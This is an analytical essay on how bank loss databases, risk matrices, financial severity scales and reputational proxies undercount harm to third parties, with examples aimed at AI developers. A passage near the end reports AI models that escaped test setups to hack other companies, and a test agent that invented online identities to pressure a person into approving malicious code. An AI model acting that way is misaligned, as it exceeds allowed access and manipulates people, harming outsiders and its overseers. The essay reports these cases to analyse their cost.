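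Suppose a large bank fails to check a client properly, and the client uses accounts at the bank to run a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with the money of later ones. The scheme collapses, and the investors, none of whom were customers of the bank, lose $10 billion. They sue, and six years later the bank settles for $300 million.

| Year | Event | Entry in the loss database |
|---|---|---|
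| 0 | The scheme collapses | None for the investors' $10 billion |
| 1 to 3 | The investors sue and the bank contests the case | Legal fees only |
| 4 | The bank decides that it will probably have to pay and sets aside $200 million | $200 million |
| 6 | The bank settles for $300 million | A further $100 million |
| 14 | The provision is more than ten years old | The $200 million drops out of the average |
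| 16 | The rest of the settlement is more than ten years old | The $100 million drops out |

The bank records the settlement in two parts because the Basel Committee treats a provision as a loss as soon as the bank makes it. When the bank settles, it adds only the difference between the settlement and the provision. The other $9.7 billion never enters the database. The recorded amount could shrink further if an insurer pays part of the settlement. If the bank sells the business concerned, it may also ask its supervisor to let it remove the loss before the ten years are up.

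This calculation ignores legal fees, treats one euro as one dollar, and assumes that the bank has the €35 billion BI from the Committee's example and had a multiplier of 1 before the affair. From year 6 to year 13, the settlement adds $30 million to the bank's average annual loss and therefore $450 million to the loss component. This raises the multiplier to about 1.024 and the capital requirement by about $130 million. If the bank had to enter the whole $10 billion, the requirement would rise by about $2.9 billion. In Australia, the multiplier would stay at 1 whichever figure the bank entered.

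Unlike a fine, this $130 million still belongs to the bank, which can invest it but has to finance that much more of its business with shareholders' funds instead of borrowing. This costs the bank only a fraction of the $130 million each year.

### Why supervisors count only the bank's losses

A bank supervisor could reply that the database serves its purpose. A bank holds capital to stay solvent, and a loss it will never have to pay cannot make it insolvent. Extra capital would not help the investors either, since the bank would not pay it out to them.

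Solvency rules already protect people other than the owners. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so they may favor large gambles backed by little capital. Depositors don't share the gains, but if the gambles fail, they or a deposit insurance fund could bear the losses. Capital requirements make shareholders carry more of that risk. Depositors do business with the bank, so they are not strictly third parties, but they don't own it. After the 2008 crisis, regulators added capital surcharges for banks whose failure would damage the wider financial system.

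The defence also relies on a division of labour, in which lawmakers address wider harms by other means, such as money-laundering rules, consumer protection, environmental permits and the right to sue. COSO's frameworks rest on a similar division, since companies that follow them treat compliance with those laws as an objective. There is also a practical case for this division, because an auditor can test whether two managers approved a payment but would struggle to give reasonable assurance that a company does society no harm.

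This is a good defence of a capital rule if the other laws work. In the example, investors recovered 3 percent of their losses under those laws. If a tougher court had led to a $3 billion settlement, the bank's database would have recorded a loss ten times as large for the same failure, even though the bank's controls would have been no worse and the investors would have lost no more.

The defence is weaker when a company outside banking uses this definition of loss to decide which dangers deserve its managers' attention. An AI developer has no depositors to protect, and its past losses are poor evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. Ten years without a settlement could mean that its safeguards are excellent, that it has been lucky, or that nobody has yet won a case against it.

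## Risk matrices and risk appetite scaled to company finances (2000s)

COSO and ISO leave each company to decide how large a loss counts as severe. Most companies do this with a severity scale, whose bands usually start with sums of money. They combine it with likelihood bands in a grid called a risk matrix and color the cells from green (acceptable) to red (immediate action needed). Matrices spread around 2000, partly because the US military's safety standard and a 1999 Australian and New Zealand risk standard encouraged their use. Staff with no training in statistics can fill one in during a meeting.

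### Building a severity scale

Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, offer a five-band template, which they wrote for COSO while at the accounting firm Deloitte. Three of the bands, slightly shortened, look like this:

| Rating | Money | Reputation | Regulation and law | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, extreme | $X million or more | Long-term international coverage | Large fines, class actions, leaders in prison | Significant injuries or deaths |
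| 3, moderate | $X million to $X million | Short-term national coverage | Breach reported and corrected at once | Out-patient treatment |
| 1, incidental | Up to $X million | Local coverage, quickly remedied | Nothing to report | None |

The scale also has a criterion for staff, which reaches 5 when several senior leaders leave. The overall rating is the highest score on any criterion, so a mistake that loses the company little money but sends an executive to prison still rates 5.

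The dollar amounts are blank because they depend on the company, which can set them as shares of its profit, revenue or capital. Suppose a board starts the top band at 5 percent of annual profit and each lower band at a fifth of the starting amount of the band above. Auditors often use 5 percent of profit as a first estimate of how large an accounting error must be to matter.

| Rating | Share of annual profit | Manufacturer earning $400 million | AI developer earning $20 billion |
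|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% or more | $20 million or more | $1 billion or more |
| 4 | 1% to 5% | $4 million to $20 million | $200 million to $1 billion |
| 3 | 0.2% to 1% | $800,000 to $4 million | $40 million to $200 million |
| 2 | 0.04% to 0.2% | $160,000 to $800,000 | $8 million to $40 million |
| 1 | Under 0.04% | Under $160,000 | Under $8 million |

A chemical spill that costs the company responsible $20 million is extreme for the manufacturer and minor for the developer. These ratings make sense as a measure of whether each company can pay, but the spill does the same damage to the river in both cases. If the manufacturer's profits grew fiftyfold, its staff would start rating such spills as minor.

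Published scales differ in the same way. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* starts its high band at an annual loss of $10 million and rates a $5 million loss as medium. The same loss is severe in *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, from Fleming College, a smaller institution in Canada, where the severe band starts at $3.5 million.

The other columns don't necessarily cover harm to outsiders. Bad publicity and fines are effects on the organization, and Fleming's "People" column rates the loss of key leaders and critical staff. Curtis and Carey's injury criterion does cover third parties, "such as customers or vendors". Both examples are people the company does business with, though the term could also include a neighbor. Curtis and Carey list the environment as a possible criterion but don't include it in their template.

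Some scales use money alone. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, gives an example. The scale's lowest band covers losses under $100,000. Losses from $5 million to $20 million are "severe", and anything larger is "catastrophic". The Macondo blowout of 2010 killed 11 workers, polluted the Gulf of Mexico and cost BP around $50 billion, but on this scale it would get the same rating as a $25 million equipment failure.

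The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, rates injury and environmental damage in their own terms:

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
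| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs a day's work or more | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Engineers who follow the standard have to look for hazards to the public as well as to military personnel, so a bystander's death counts whether or not anyone sues. The environmental column also separates reversible from irreversible damage. Human rights guidance likewise considers whether a harm can be undone, along with its scale and scope. The money column adds up repairs, clean-up, injuries, environmental liabilities and known fines. It doesn't mention lost trade, so the losses of shops that closed during the blackout might not count here either.

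This scale's top category, though, starts at one death, so it covers both an accident that kills a mechanic and one that destroys a city. The Pentagon amended the standard in 2023 as part of a wider effort to protect civilians in war, but left the severity categories unchanged. According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the amendment added a definition of civilian harm that includes damage to the essential services civilians depend on, and an instruction for engineers to identify requirements for reducing such harm.

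### Risk appetite and what the firm can afford

Boards usually base their risk appetite on the same finances. They might start with the most the company could lose without breaking its agreements with lenders or running out of money, then choose a limit well below that. The developer in the table might require its chance of losing more than $4 billion in a year, a fifth of its profit, to stay below 1 in 100.

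Managers then turn the firm's risk appetite into tolerances for particular activities, for example no more than $40 million a year in payment fraud. They also set escalation limits, which determine who may accept a risk. A team manager might be allowed to accept risks rated 1 or 2, a division head a 3, and the chief executive a 4, while only the board could accept a 5.

Suppose a flaw in one of the developer's products could let thieves take $500 million from strangers' bank accounts, and the developer's lawyers expect the company to pay only $30 million of that. This risk scores a 2 on the money scale, so a team manager could accept it, and the board might never hear about it.

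MIL-STD-882E requires formal agreement from a "user representative" of equivalent rank before anyone accepts a risk rated serious or high. Before the system enters operational use, such as during a test, the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk fills this role. A company's escalation limits don't normally give outsiders a comparable say in which risks it accepts.

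Risk appetite also determines the colors in the matrix. Curtis and Carey explain that a company that wants more risk moves the boundaries between risk levels toward the upper right, where likelihood and severity are greatest. This can turn a red cell yellow without making anything safer. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that this is unavoidable because risk depends on how someone feels about the possible outcomes as well as on the outcomes and their probabilities. In Wall's view, the colors and scores are meaningless unless the decision maker's preferences determine them.

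Wall, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a forecast of earthquake costs over 20 years as an example. A decision maker who treats any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, while one who sets the threshold at 28 units finds it acceptable. Wall also notes that Kaplan and Garrick's influential 1981 definition of risk deliberately left out preferences. They were writing about risks to the public, and expected the public to settle its preferences through democratic politics. A company's matrix uses the directors' preferences instead, even when the harm would fall on strangers.

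Companies with more data may combine their risks into one figure, such as earnings at risk. If this is $4 billion at 99 percent confidence, the company expects to lose more than $4 billion in only one year in a hundred. The board can compare that directly with its risk appetite. But the figure doesn't show how much the company could lose in that one year. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster may barely change the figure, whether the disaster would cost the company $2 billion or everything it owns.

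### What Cox proved about risk matrices

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that risk matrices can mislead even when staff put every risk in the right bands. He defined the true size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its severity, then examined how well the colors of a matrix reflect it.

One problem with risk matrices is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. Cox found that typical matrices can unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that when two risks have the same rating, picking the larger one is a matter of chance.

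Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe how Cox demonstrated this with a matrix of only four cells. Let probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and split each at 0.5. A risk in the lower half of both is low, and a risk in the upper half of just one is medium. Now suppose that worse events are less likely, so that

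probability = 0.75 − severity.

| Severity | Probability | Matrix rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every medium risk on this line has a true size below 0.125, and every low risk is at least that large. Anyone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

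Results this bad occur only when probability and severity are negatively correlated. This is common, partly because companies and regulators have already worked to make the most severe accidents rare, but it doesn't guarantee a bad ranking. Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996, and found a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Range compression was clear, with risks rated low differing by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked the real infections correctly across categories, and the researchers got reversals only after adding four artificial data points. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

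Cox also worked out which color schemes satisfy three rules. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small increase in probability and severity shouldn't take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should get the same color, at least at the red and green ends of the scale. They can't always match, because lines of equal risk are curves and the cells are rectangles. From these rules Cox proved that the bottom row (the least likely events) and the left column (the least severe) must be green. Under these rules, a three-by-three matrix in three colors has only one valid coloring.

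This is awkward for catastrophes. The lowest probability band normally starts at zero, so every cell in the bottom row includes some events with almost no risk, and coloring one of those cells red would break the rules. But the top severity band normally has no upper limit. In Curtis and Carey's template, the cell where these two bands meet covers every event that happens once a century or less and costs more than $X million. Some of those risks are negligible and others are enormous, so no single color suits them all. The Department of Defense compromises by rating a catastrophic but "improbable" accident as medium.

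Many companies multiply the impact and likelihood ratings, although Curtis and Carey warn that the numbers are only labels. In their template, an extreme event that happens less than once a century scores 5 (5 × 1), lower than a moderate loss every 30 years, which scores 9 (3 × 3). They describe a company that sent 12 of its 60 risks to the board, all 12 rated at least 3.3 out of 5 for likelihood. The list included copper prices, a work stoppage and new local competitors.

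Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, whose research JPT summarizes, examined 30 petroleum papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. Most of the papers colored the cells inconsistently. Moving the edges of the bands could substantially change the order of the risks. The researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists many of the same flaws more than a decade after Cox's paper and describes matrices as established tools in many industries.

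### Two disasters in one cell

Suppose the developer that earns $20 billion a year has assets of $500 billion. Its top severity band is "over $1 billion". Event A is a fire that destroys an uninsured data center worth $2 billion and hurts nobody. Event B is a catastrophe that the developer's model makes possible. It does $5 trillion of damage to outsiders and bankrupts the developer. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year.

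| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the firm | $2 billion | $500 billion |
| Loss to outsiders, before compensation | None | $5 trillion |
| Firm's expected loss per year | $2 million | $500 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss per year | None | $5 billion |
| Cell in the matrix | Over $1 billion, rare | Over $1 billion, rare |

The matrix puts A and B in the same top band, even though B is 250 times as bad as A for the firm's owners. Its scale also measures only the firm's losses, so it leaves out the harm to outsiders, which for B is ten times the harm to the owners. Altogether, B costs society 2,500 times as much as A.

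Adding the firm's $500 billion loss to the outsiders' $5 trillion would double-count any damages the firm pays. If the developer paid out everything it owns as damages, the victims would be $4.5 trillion worse off and the owners $500 billion worse off, so the total would still be $5 trillion. Damages change who bears the loss without adding to it. Legal fees do add to it, because the lawyers could have done other work with their time. If the disaster destroyed part of the developer's value, the victims would collect less, and some of the owners' loss would add to the total. Some of that loss might also go to competitors as higher profits.

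The burnt data center in event A is a loss to society as well as to the developer. If the developer had instead paid $2 billion to a competitor after losing a patent case, it would have lost the same amount, but society would have lost little beyond the legal costs.

Even as a first screen, the matrix could exclude A and B from closer analysis, because their score of 5 is below that of the moderate loss every 30 years. Curtis and Carey recommend that companies analyze their most important risks in more detail after the screen, which would distinguish A from B if both passed it. B also satisfies the board's appetite statement if it is the only large risk, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than $4 billion is well under the limit of 1 in 100.

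### Which remedies work

Two more events help test the usual repairs. Event C does $600 billion of damage to outsiders and bankrupts the developer. Event D does $50 billion of damage, but investigators never trace it to the developer, which loses only $10 million. Assume that B, C and D all kill people and that each is as likely as A.

| Severity scale | Separates A from B? | Separates B from C? | Rates D above A? |
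|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's loss, top band over $1 billion | No | No | No |
| Firm's loss, with more bands or a logarithmic scale | Yes | No | No |
| Added column for public harm, top band "any deaths" | Yes | No | Unclear |
| The same columns, worst one decides | No | No | No, they tie |
| Total loss to everyone, logarithmic scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More bands reduce range compression. If the developer adds bands starting at $10 billion and $100 billion, A and B end up two bands apart, but B and C still share a band because the developer loses $500 billion in both. Bands starting at $1 trillion and $10 trillion would always be empty on a scale of the developer's own losses.

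A logarithmic scale, on which each band covers losses ten times as large as the last, is a systematic way to add bands. If the likelihood bands are also tenfold, staff can add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them, and Cox's ranking errors become manageable. Risks within a single cell can still differ by up to a factor of 100 in expected loss, so risks whose scores are one apart may be ranked in the wrong order. If no band is open-ended, risks whose scores are two or more apart are always ranked correctly. Avoiding open-ended bands requires splitting "once in 100 years or less" into smaller bands too, and someone must then be able to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

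Of the usual fixes, only a separate column for public harm deals with harm the firm doesn't pay for. Event A rates 5 for money and 1 for public harm, while B rates 5 for both, so a board that looks at both columns can tell them apart. Event D rates 2 for money and 5 for public harm, which at least draws attention to it. Whether D is worse than A depends on how the board weighs the columns. If the top band for public harm is "any deaths", B and C still look the same, as would an accident that killed one person.

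Setting the overall rating by the worst column raises D from 2 to 5, so a small loss to the company can't lower the rating of a serious public harm. But it gives A and B the same overall rating again, since each has a 5 in at least one column. A company that uses this rule therefore needs to keep the separate ratings in its register and extend the public-harm column well beyond a single death.

Only a scale of total losses passes all three tests. With tenfold bands, A falls between $1 billion and $10 billion, D between $10 billion and $100 billion, C between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and B above that. Staff would have to assign a dollar value to deaths or record them in a parallel column with bands at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They would also have to count damages only once.

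Such a scale no longer comes from the company's finances, so they can't determine which cells should be red. A board that knows the company can afford to lose $4 billion still doesn't know what chance of a $5 trillion disaster is tolerable for everyone else. It would need a limit from elsewhere, such as those British regulators set for deaths among the public. The rating also wouldn't change the developer's incentives, because the developer would still be judgment-proof.

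## Reputation as a stand-in for public harm (from 1995)

Many severity scales have a column for reputation but none for harm to the public. Staff using them can argue that the reputation column covers public harm indirectly, because an event that hurts many people will also ruin the company's reputation.

### Brent Spar and secondary risk

In 1995 Shell had the British government's permission to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, and drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany. The Times' *Running risk of public outrage* (1999) describes a "blitz of firebombs" on the stations. Shell's German company flew in Peter Sandman, a consultant known for separating how dangerous something is from how angry it makes people. Shell gave up the plan in June 1995.

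In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, traces the practice of managing reputation to this affair. Power describes rapid growth in books, conferences and senior risk jobs after 1995, which was also the year Barings collapsed. Basel II left reputational risk out of its capital rules for operational risk, but in Power's experience, by 2004 most businesspeople would often name reputation as the risk that worried them most.

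Power distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor gets sued or loses its reputation over them. Power complained that organizations were spending more and more of their effort on secondary risk. The difference matters when a company chooses a treatment. A water company worried about contamination can replace its filters, which protects its customers and its reputation, or hire a better press office, which protects only its reputation. If the register lists the risk as "reputational damage from contamination", both count as treatments.

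Power also thought that reputation reverses the accountant's idea of materiality. Accountants usually ignore small sums, but a minor fine can do great damage if newspapers and courts take it up. Since almost anything might cause such damage, managers try to control everything and write defensive paperwork, such as university references that now give employers little useful information. The lecture relies more on impressions than data, and Power concedes that managing reputation is rational for a company whose main asset is its brand.

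### What the proxy has to get right

The reputation column rests on the claim that the worse the harm to the public, the larger the firm's reputational loss. If this is true, ranking a company's risks by reputational loss gives the same order as ranking them by public harm.

That would be enough for ranking, but not for deciding how much to spend on safety. Wehrly, in *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, cites the standard economic result that the expected total penalty for an illegal activity should equal its total cost to society. This penalty includes legal penalties and lost reputation, so if the reputational loss is small, the legal penalties have to be larger.

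Brent Spar is an awkward first example for the claim that reputational loss can stand in for public harm. According to Power, sinking the buoy was calculated to be the least harmful option for the environment, but Shell failed to explain this to the public. Shell therefore lost business over a plan that may have been the best available. Losing too much reputation over a small harm makes a company too careful about some things. Losing too little after a great harm is more dangerous for the public, and it is the error that researchers can look for in share prices.

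### Measuring lost reputation

Researchers usually measure reputational loss with an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of some bad news with what it would probably have been without the news. They first look at how the shares normally move with the market. If *R* is the return on the company's shares that day and *M* is the return on the whole market, then

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*),

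where *α* and *β* come from the company's own trading history over the previous year or so. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement, convert the total into money, and subtract any fines and compensation. They treat what is left as lost reputation.

Suppose a bank worth £10 billion has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2. A regulator announces that the bank has misled its customers. The market rises 1 percent that day, so the bank's shares should have risen 1.2 percent. Instead they fall 2 percent, so the abnormal return is −3.2 percent, a loss of £320 million. Subtracting a £15 million fine and £12 million in compensation leaves an estimated reputational loss of £293 million.

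This works only if the news surprises investors and they can see the full legal costs, including fines and settlements. In the United States they often can't, because a case may unfold over several years, from a leaked investigation to an official one, then a fine, and then private lawsuits.

### British penalties from 2001 to 2011

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by using British cases. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, normally kept investigations secret until they ended, then published the offence and the penalty together. Investors also rarely sued afterwards, so the announcement gave the market nearly all the information at once.

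The researchers collected 341 announcements by the FSA and the London Stock Exchange and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 cases because the news was already public, 7 because the regulator hadn't stated the compensation, 3 because the company had changed owners and 5 because other news about the company came out at the same time. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the offence had harmed the firm's customers or investors, for example through unsuitable mortgage products or late announcements to shareholders. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties. Most of these 14 offences were failures to report share transactions or to check for money laundering.

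| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return, day before to day after | −2.62% | +0.24% | −1.68% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.15% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None | 0.12% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) | 1.41% |

Reputational losses averaged about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation combined. These losses came entirely from cases in which customers or investors were harmed. When the victims were third parties, the fines were slightly larger, but share prices rose by a small amount that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator hadn't found anything worse.

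They also checked whether shareholders were only pricing in the profit the firm would lose by giving up a business. Losses were no larger when the offence had clearly been profitable, which suggests that they reflected damage to the firm's reputation. The pattern held when they added back most of the excluded cases, for a total of 80.

Another of their results counts against the proxy even among customers and investors. The reputational loss was not clearly related to the size of the penalty, although FSA policy was for penalties to reflect the seriousness of the breach. Penalties also depended on factors such as cooperation, so they are a rough measure of seriousness, but one would still expect some connection.

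These results may not carry over to serious public harm. Fourteen cases is a small sample. The average for third parties has a standard error of around 1.1 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a real fall of 1 or even 2 percent, although the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. The offences were also mild, and investors might react differently to ones that caused deaths. HSBC and UBS, for example, each paid £100,000 for faulty transaction reports, which had no obvious victims.

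### Pollution and false accounts

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value. The losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation, even though pollution has obvious victims.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first reported an allegation. In cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of the company's value, while the share price loss averaged only 0.62 percent. In a slightly narrower sample, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the share price loss to reputation, but couldn't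 distinguish that part from zero. Share price losses rose with the eventual fine or damages but not with the cost of the clean-up, which is probably the closest thing in the data to a measure of the harm.

The earlier evidence comes from before social media and before many investors paid attention to companies' environmental records. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with newer data. They found smaller share price falls, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average.

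Companies that deceive their own investors fare much worse. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 cases that US authorities opened over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of this loss corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. Expected legal penalties made up 9 percent, and lost reputation made up the remaining two-thirds, more than 7.5 times the penalties. In Britain, the reputational loss from harming customers and investors is also about 7.5 times the fines and compensation.

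False accounts cost companies a quarter of their value in lost reputation, while pollution costs them almost nothing in lost reputation. This would be strange if reputational loss followed public harm, because pollution sometimes kills people and false accounts, though they can be very harmful, usually don't.

### Why strangers' losses barely register

The usual explanation is that a reputation is worth money because it gets a company better terms from the people it deals with. Lenders who trust its accounts charge less interest, customers who trust its products pay more, and suppliers who expect to be paid don't ask for cash in advance. When the company cheats one of these groups, that group changes its terms or leaves. Karpoff and colleagues found that firms that relied more on such informal trust lost more reputation over false accounts.

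Suppose a steelworks poisons a river. A town downstream loses its drinking water, but it doesn't buy steel or lend money to the steelworks, so it has no terms of business to change. A carmaker that buys the steel still gets the same quality at the same price, so its buyers may be appalled but have no commercial reason to go elsewhere. The town has to rely on the courts, the regulator or other people's sympathy.

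*Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) shows that even customers may not be able to do much about a company's violations. Power companies' operating income was unaffected after violations, and consumers bore some of the financial burden through electricity prices.

### Cases where harm to outsiders was expensive

Some companies have lost enormous sums after hurting strangers. Davis reports in *Gap between PR on safety & reality hit BP* that BP's share price halved from about £6 after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 (the Macondo disaster). Most of the people it hurt around the Gulf of Mexico had no dealings with BP. But the disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion before tax, so an event study would attribute much of the fall to the expected bill. The US government, which was a BP customer, also barred the company from new federal contracts for more than a year.

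Volkswagen is the other standard example. In September 2015 US regulators announced that its diesel cars contained software that cheated emissions tests. The extra fumes harmed anyone who breathed them, and the company lost about a third of its market value, some €25 billion, in two trading days. Fines, settlements and repairs have since cost it more than €30 billion. Subtracting those costs from the fall in market value would leave no reputational loss, though investors in 2015 could only guess at the final bill. Volkswagen had also deceived its own customers, who thought they were buying clean cars, so the case can't show how much it would have lost had it harmed only strangers.

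Boycotts are better evidence for the proxy. The German drivers who avoided Shell had no personal stake in the seabed, but they cared about it and could easily buy petrol elsewhere. Employees can act in the same way. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The staff feared mostly for foreigners who would never deal with Google. An AI developer has particular reason to worry about such protests, because its best researchers are hard to replace and competitors would gladly hire them.

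Both routes depend on publicity and on how people feel about the victims. They probably work better for harms with a clear culprit and striking pictures than for harms that are spread thinly or hard to trace. They also require a rival that looks better, because a customer or researcher gains little by switching if every developer's models carry the same danger.

Customers can also learn something about a firm's product from the harm it does to strangers. The accounting firm Andersen collapsed after its client Enron did, although most of the people who lost money on Enron had never hired Andersen. Companies pay for an audit largely so that investors will believe their accounts. Investors no longer trusted Andersen's signature, so the firm's other clients had a selfish reason to leave.

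Event studies may also miss slow losses. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) cites research that found companies' shares lagged by about 9 percent in the year after an extreme cyber incident and 14 percent over two years. A three-day window would miss most of that. Over two years, though, it's harder to tell how much of the lag the incident caused, and in many breaches the victims are the company's own customers.

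Even a strong reputational effect would not help rank the largest harms, because lost customers and departing staff, like lawsuits, can't cost a company more than it has.

### How listed companies describe AI risk

US listed companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing, the Form 10-K. Vien's *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (2025) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 58 percent in 2024, then to 72 percent in 2025, based on filings up to mid-August. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) later put the 2025 figure at 83 percent.

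The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that reputation was the most common worry in the mid-August count, appearing in 38 percent of the companies' filings, compared with 20 percent for cybersecurity. Forty-five companies were concerned about AI projects that fail to deliver, 42 about mistakes in tools that customers use, and 24 about privacy. These are mostly harms that a customer would notice. A model that helps criminals rob people who have never heard of its developer doesn't fit into such a list as easily as a chatbot that gives passengers the wrong refund rules. The 350 large European companies that The Conference Board examined mentioned cybersecurity most often, and they treated reputation as a "transmission channel" through which an AI failure leads to lost customers and closer scrutiny.

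In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University reached a different ranking. They searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 US companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. They then closely read the AI passages in 50 filings, which averaged 11 sentences on legal risk, 8 on competition, 5 on risks to society and 2 on reputation.

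Part of the difference comes from what the Conference Board and the Maastricht team counted. The Conference Board counted companies, and a single sentence was enough to include one. It also classified privacy failures and chatbot errors as reputational risks when companies presented them that way, whereas the Maastricht team had separate categories for privacy, misinformation and system failures under risks to society.

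The 50 filings included those of the ten largest US technology companies, among them Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, or job losses or environmental harm caused by AI. When the technology companies discussed risks to society, they often attributed these risks to misuse by others. The sample predates the risk factors that Anthropic wrote for its stock market listing.

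These filings don't reliably show what companies care about. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a lot of boilerplate. The law also requires companies to disclose only risks to themselves and their investors, so a director who worried about a pandemic would not have to mention it unless it threatened the share price. Still, if companies expected great public harm to ruin their reputations, it ought to appear in these filings as a business risk. The most extreme harms did not appear in the 50 filings that the researchers read.

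### AI models that broke into other companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had harmed outsiders directly by getting into other companies' systems. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that an outside testing firm had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which let Meta's model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in another company's service. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its own tests, for which it had deliberately switched off some safeguards, had invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code.

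These cases would suit an event study, but no published one seems to have measured the market's reaction. Anthropic was still private that summer, so it had no daily share price. Meta's shares trade daily, but its announcement was the third such disclosure in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026), so investors may already have half expected it. The date is also uncertain by a day, since CBS News says Meta revealed the breach on a Wednesday and Ortutay says Thursday. For a company worth $1 trillion, an ordinary 1 percent move is $10 billion, which would hide almost any plausible loss from one hacked service.

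The British results suggest there would be little reaction, since the hacked companies were outsiders, but Andersen's collapse suggests a reason to doubt this. A business about to give an AI agent access to its own network may take a break-in elsewhere as a warning about the product, and delay the purchase or ask for a lower price. The developer's loss would then depend on how likely its customers think they are to be hacked themselves, which may have little to do with the damage the model did to the company it hacked.

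## Bank rules that count harm to outsiders (after 2008)

Lawsuits, fines and lost customers make a company bear only part of the harm it causes. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors began to estimate directly how much damage a bank's failure would do to the rest of the economy, and required the banks that could do the most damage to hold extra capital. British regulators later required financial firms to limit service disruptions according to the harm they would cause clients and markets.

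### How one bank's losses spread

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, had financed property and other assets that were hard to sell quickly largely with short-term loans, some of which it had to renew every day. In September 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them and Lehman went bankrupt. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled their money out of similar funds, and those funds cut back their lending to ordinary companies. Lehman's failure was only one cause of the recession, but most of the people who lost their jobs in it had never dealt with the bank. US unemployment rose from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009.

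Lehman's managers also misjudged their own risks, but better judgment would not have removed the problem. A bank might correctly calculate that it has a 1 percent chance of failing each year and decide that the profits justify the risk. Its shareholders could reasonably agree, even if a failure would cost the rest of the economy many times what it would cost them.

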